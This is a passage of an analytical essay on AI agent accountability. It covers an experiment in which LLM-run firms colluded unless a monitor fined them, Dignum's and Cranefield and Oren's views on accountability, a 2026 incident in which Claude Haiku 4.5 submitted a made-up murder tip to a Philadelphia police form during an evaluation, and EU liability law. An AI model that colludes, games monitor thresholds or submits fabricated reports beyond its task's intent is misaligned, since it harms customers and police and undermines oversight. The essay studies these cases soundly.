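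They tested three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each prompt banned collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring. In the third, one program monitored the market for signs of collusion and another applied a published scale of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, then suspension. Firms could regain good standing. The tests used all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including three that matched a model with itself. Each pairing played 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs in each.

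| Regime | Mean grade | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Institution | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The institution lowered the mean grade in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and with GPT-5 Mini in both firms the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though 15 runs are few. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the contrast with a condition for deterrence:

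p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If the condition holds, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude. Under the written ban, S was zero. Under the institution, firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action.

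The experiment is good evidence that an enforced rule can work where a stated one fails, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. In the third regime, the firms also received a notice each round with their current status and advice to diversify across products, and no regime gave them these notices without the penalties. The detector measured the same two quantities that determined the grade, specialisation and market share, so a firm that learned to meet the detector's thresholds would also earn a good grade. Total profit fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but fines may account for some of the drop, so it doesn't prove that customers paid less. The authors acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test.

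*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) helps to show when such results should carry over. Han uses "institution" broadly, for rules about who sees, reports and checks information. In one task, 16 cards each held a clue to a single answer. Four agents running a small Llama model took four cards each, and the system checked and pooled their reports. They always found the answer, and their accuracy was 58 percentage points higher than that of a much larger Llama model with the same cards and number of calls but no such arrangement. Han concludes that the advantage disappears when the institution relies on signals that nobody can check, or when a stronger model can do the same work by itself. Output in a market is easy to check, but it is often hard to check whether an assistant has respected someone's privacy. In those cases, a rule with penalties may achieve little more than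 a written ban.

The market institution does keep the kind of record OMNI's designers had in mind. Each penalty goes into a log that cannot be altered, with the rule, the evidence and the firm's change of status. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats keeping appropriate logs as a norm in itself. But like the conference, the institution makes no allowance for justified violations. A firm can recover its standing by waiting or by changing its output, but it cannot argue that it specialised for a good reason, such as making one product more cheaply.

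## Can an agent itself be accountable?

The firms in the market experiment colluded less when a program could fine them, but the money was simulated. If real customers had overpaid, they could not have recovered anything from a language model. So whether an agent can be accountable depends partly on whether accountability includes paying for harm. Dignum changed her use of the term within weeks of the IJCAI conference.

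### Dignum's later definitions

*Responsible Autonomy* included blame and liability in accountability. Dignum's article *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published in the journal of the International Telecommunication Union, reduced accountability to the need to explain and justify decisions to users and others who deal with the system. She treated answering for a decision as part of responsibility, which she described as both the role of people and a capability of AI systems. Her 2018 editorial for a journal issue on ethics and AI and her 2019 book, also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on people.

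| Text | What the system must do | What falls to people |
|---|---|---|
| ITU article, September 2017 | Explain and justify its decisions, answer for them and identify errors | Full responsibility, for owners or users; rules on liability, for governments and citizens |
| Editorial, 2018 | Weigh the values of different stakeholders and explain its reasoning | Responsibility for developing AI in line with human values |
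| Book, 2019 | Explain and justify its decisions to users and others concerned | Responsibility, defined as the role of people in relation to AI systems |

In the ITU article, Dignum wrote that responsibility is fundamental to intelligence and that no system can be truly intelligent without understanding it. She revised this sentence in the editorial to say that responsibility is fundamental to autonomy and should be a core stance of AI research, which makes it something researchers should have. In the ITU article she also asks who is to blame when a self-driving car harms a pedestrian, and lists the car itself as a candidate because its behaviour depends on its own learning. In a set of lecture slides, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, she gives the chain of responsibility as researchers, developers, manufacturers, users, owners and governments. She also says there that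 the issue should be whether people have made the assumptions and options clear, rather than what answer a system gives to a moral dilemma. This makes the trolley exercise of 2017 look less important.

The 2019 book still defines accountability as something the system provides, although Dignum and her colleagues had written in 2018 that accountability must remain with humans. The definition would be clearer if it called what the machine provides "explanation" instead.

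### Dignum's position in 2026

Dignum published *No, AI will not kill us all* on her blog, *Thinking in Public*, on 12 September 2026, after journalists had asked her about AI "taking control". She objects that such headlines draw attention away from the people responsible and towards "something that no one can hold to account". An agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, and people grant all of these, so it does only what people or organisations have made possible. If they give it broad permissions and nobody oversees it, she calls that a failure of governance, not a property of the technology.

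Dignum cites three public scandals as evidence. In the Netherlands, an automated risk system led to false accusations of benefit fraud against tens of thousands of families. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices based on averaged incomes. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters because of faulty accounting software. Dignum argues that in each case people deployed software without oversight and gave those it harmed no recourse.

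These cases show how much damage an organisation can do by treating software as beyond question, but they are weaker evidence about autonomous agents. Neither income averaging nor an accounting program chooses its own steps towards a goal. An official could have worked out by hand what Robodebt would do to someone with irregular earnings, but it is harder to predict the effects of an agent that chooses its own steps.

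Dignum objects to holding the agent itself accountable for the harm, but not to agents that can reason about rules, which she and Frank Dignum called for in *Agentifying Agentic AI*.

### Agents that give accounts

Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren want agents themselves to answer for some of what they do. In *Designing for Accountable Agents* (April 2026), they ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts of its conduct, demand accounts from others and improve as a result. They leave aside the accountability of the companies that develop and deploy AI. They also don't try to settle on one definition of accountability, and they cite a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations.

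They concentrate on a process, which they take from Thomas Schillemans, a scholar of public administration. It has three phases:

- Information: whoever performed the task reports on what it did.
- Debate: the party entitled to an answer asks further questions, and the performer explains or defends its conduct.
- Judgment: the questioner reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

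Cranefield and Oren include remedies other than sanctions. The questioner can have the error corrected, require compensation, or change the system to prevent the failure from happening again. A remedy doesn't have to involve blame. For example, a tribunal might clear a contractor who followed every safety rule and still recommend a new rule.

Their fictional example is a relief operation after an earthquake, in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route and takes a different route, which should delay it by an hour. An obstacle that is not on its map then delays it by several more hours, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

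The operator asks for an account. The supply robot produces its planned path and explains that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. Its rule allowed this only if the mission had a priority above 5 and the latest map was at least a day old. The priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

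So the robot followed its rule, but the rule was unsuitable for an earthquake, when the ground can change within hours. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies. The operator also orders more frequent mapping flights for a week, which means postponing the drones' maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. This time the operator's supervisor investigates, finds that the operator had not consulted a technician, and introduces a rule requiring it.

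It took several questions in the debate to trace the detour to the threshold in the rule. A log would not have shown this, and from the path alone the detour might have looked like the robot's mistake. Nobody punishes a robot, and the remedies are new rules, new orders and a replacement delivery. The operator shows the clearest lapse of judgement.

Cranefield and Oren think sanctions can work on software, because a rational agent will put more effort into a goal if it could be penalised for failing. The market experiment gives this some support. But a penalty that changes an agent's behaviour does not help the person the agent has already harmed.

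The political scientist Jonathan Fox, whom they cite, distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to produce answers, from hard accountability, where someone can also impose sanctions or compensation. The robots in the example can take part in the soft kind, while Dignum's post is mostly about the hard kind, which removes much of the apparent disagreement. The remaining dispute is whether an agent can be a party to accountability, rather than only a good witness, if it can answer questions and change its behaviour but has nothing of its own to lose.

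The supply robot seems better described as a witness. Like the meal robot, it could report a number that it had not chosen, and it could not make up for the result. It was an unusually reliable witness because it acted on explicit rules and could cite the one that had decided its action. A language model, by contrast, can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced its action. Cranefield and Oren recognise the general problem and propose testing whether an agent's account is a sound explanation of its behaviour.

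### The responsibility gap

If an agent can only provide evidence about a decision, someone else has to answer for it. Dignum's 2017 papers make it hard to say why that is fair, because both assign full control and responsibility to owners or users while acknowledging that nobody can always direct or predict what the systems do.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker or operator of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so he concludes that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does. In his view, society must either stop using such machines or accept that they will do harm for which no one can be held responsible in the traditional sense.

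Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether such a gap appears depends on what people decide about responsibility while they develop and adopt the technology. Technical complexity does not automatically create one, because people can refuse to accept machines for which nobody is responsible.

One can also answer Matthias by pointing to the maker's earlier decision to release the machine. The maker may not have known what the machine would do, but knew that they could not predict its behaviour. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have known which child it would bite.

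This reply works when the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It is less convincing when nobody had imagined the harm, or when the maker took every known precaution. Cranefield and Oren discuss a similar problem with storm drains. A city council that maintains its drains for a flood expected once in 20 years can defend itself after a flood expected once in 100, especially if other cities maintain theirs to the same standard. Cranefield and Oren leave open how such a best practice would develop for agents. Until one does, it will be hard to tell bad luck from carelessness.

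Dignum's two statements can be reconciled if she drops the word "control". Nobody has full control over a system whose actions they cannot always direct, but its owner can still be fully responsible for it, as owners of dangerous animals are under the law in many countries.

Dignum's 2026 argument also needs a limit, because enabling an action is too weak a test of who must answer for it. Her list of things that people grant to agents includes energy, and an electricity company enables everything that happens in a data centre. The scandals she cites suggest narrowing accountability to the people who chose to deploy the system and could have limited or supervised it. It seems reasonable that these people always owe an explanation when the system does harm. Whether they also deserve blame should depend on what they could have foreseen and what they did about it.

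### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident disclosed in October 2026 is a good test of these ideas. Dignum's post and Cranefield and Oren's paper both predate the disclosure, so applying their views to the incident is an extrapolation.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It made up a claim that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not ban submitting forms.

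Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The tip had never reached the homicide investigators.

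The model might have produced some account of its actions that night if anyone had asked. By October, a new session of the same model would have had to rely on the record, as any other reader would. The police had the form, but it appeared to come from a member of the public, so they had no reason to question an AI company. Only Anthropic could know both which model had acted and what its instructions were, and it gave an account 81 days after the event.

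The later phases took place mostly in public. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact and that it was changing its training. Neither news story mentions a penalty.

Detecting the bad outcome took 72 of the 81 days, and the process that Cranefield and Oren describe could not begin until then. They leave detection to each field and pose no research question about it. A model that could explain itself perfectly would not have shortened those 72 days. The conference rules at least named the roles that had to notice a late review. Dignum's diagnosis of missing oversight fits this part of the case better.

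There is no responsibility gap here either. Nobody could have predicted this particular tip, but anyone who lets an agent submit forms on random live websites can expect some to reach people who take them seriously. Anthropic chose the task, the access and the limits. The police also enabled the tip by putting an open form online, but it would be absurd to make them answer for it.

The model's judgement still matters. A careful person given the same instructions would probably have seen that a made-up lead in a murder case counted as "anything destructive". This is a reason to want agents that understand the purpose of a rule, even if a company is accountable when they don't.

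### Legal personality and liability in the EU

Compensation is the remedy an agent is least able to provide, since it owns nothing. *Responsible Autonomy* mentions the idea of legal personhood for machines. In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they caused.

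More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, an expert group set up by the Commission advised against it in 2019, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Dignum wrote something close to this six years later. Electronic persons would also have needed money, presumably from owners or insurers, and an owner might have used the arrangement to limit its own losses.

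As of December 2026, liability in the EU still falls on people and companies. Someone who uses an agent carelessly can be liable under national law, but the injured party usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier and withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who provide and deploy AI systems but does not give victims a general right to damages.

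In the EU, manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault. The 1985 directive that established this rule does not mention software, so lawyers have disputed whether it applies to programs. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

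The new directive closes much of Matthias's gap in law because a manufacturer can be liable for behaviour it did not foresee. Under its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states have some freedom to restrict this defence.

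Even these rules would do little for a European police force that received a false tip. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and loss of personal files. Detectives' wasted time doesn't qualify. The force would have to find out that the tip came from a machine and then look to national law.
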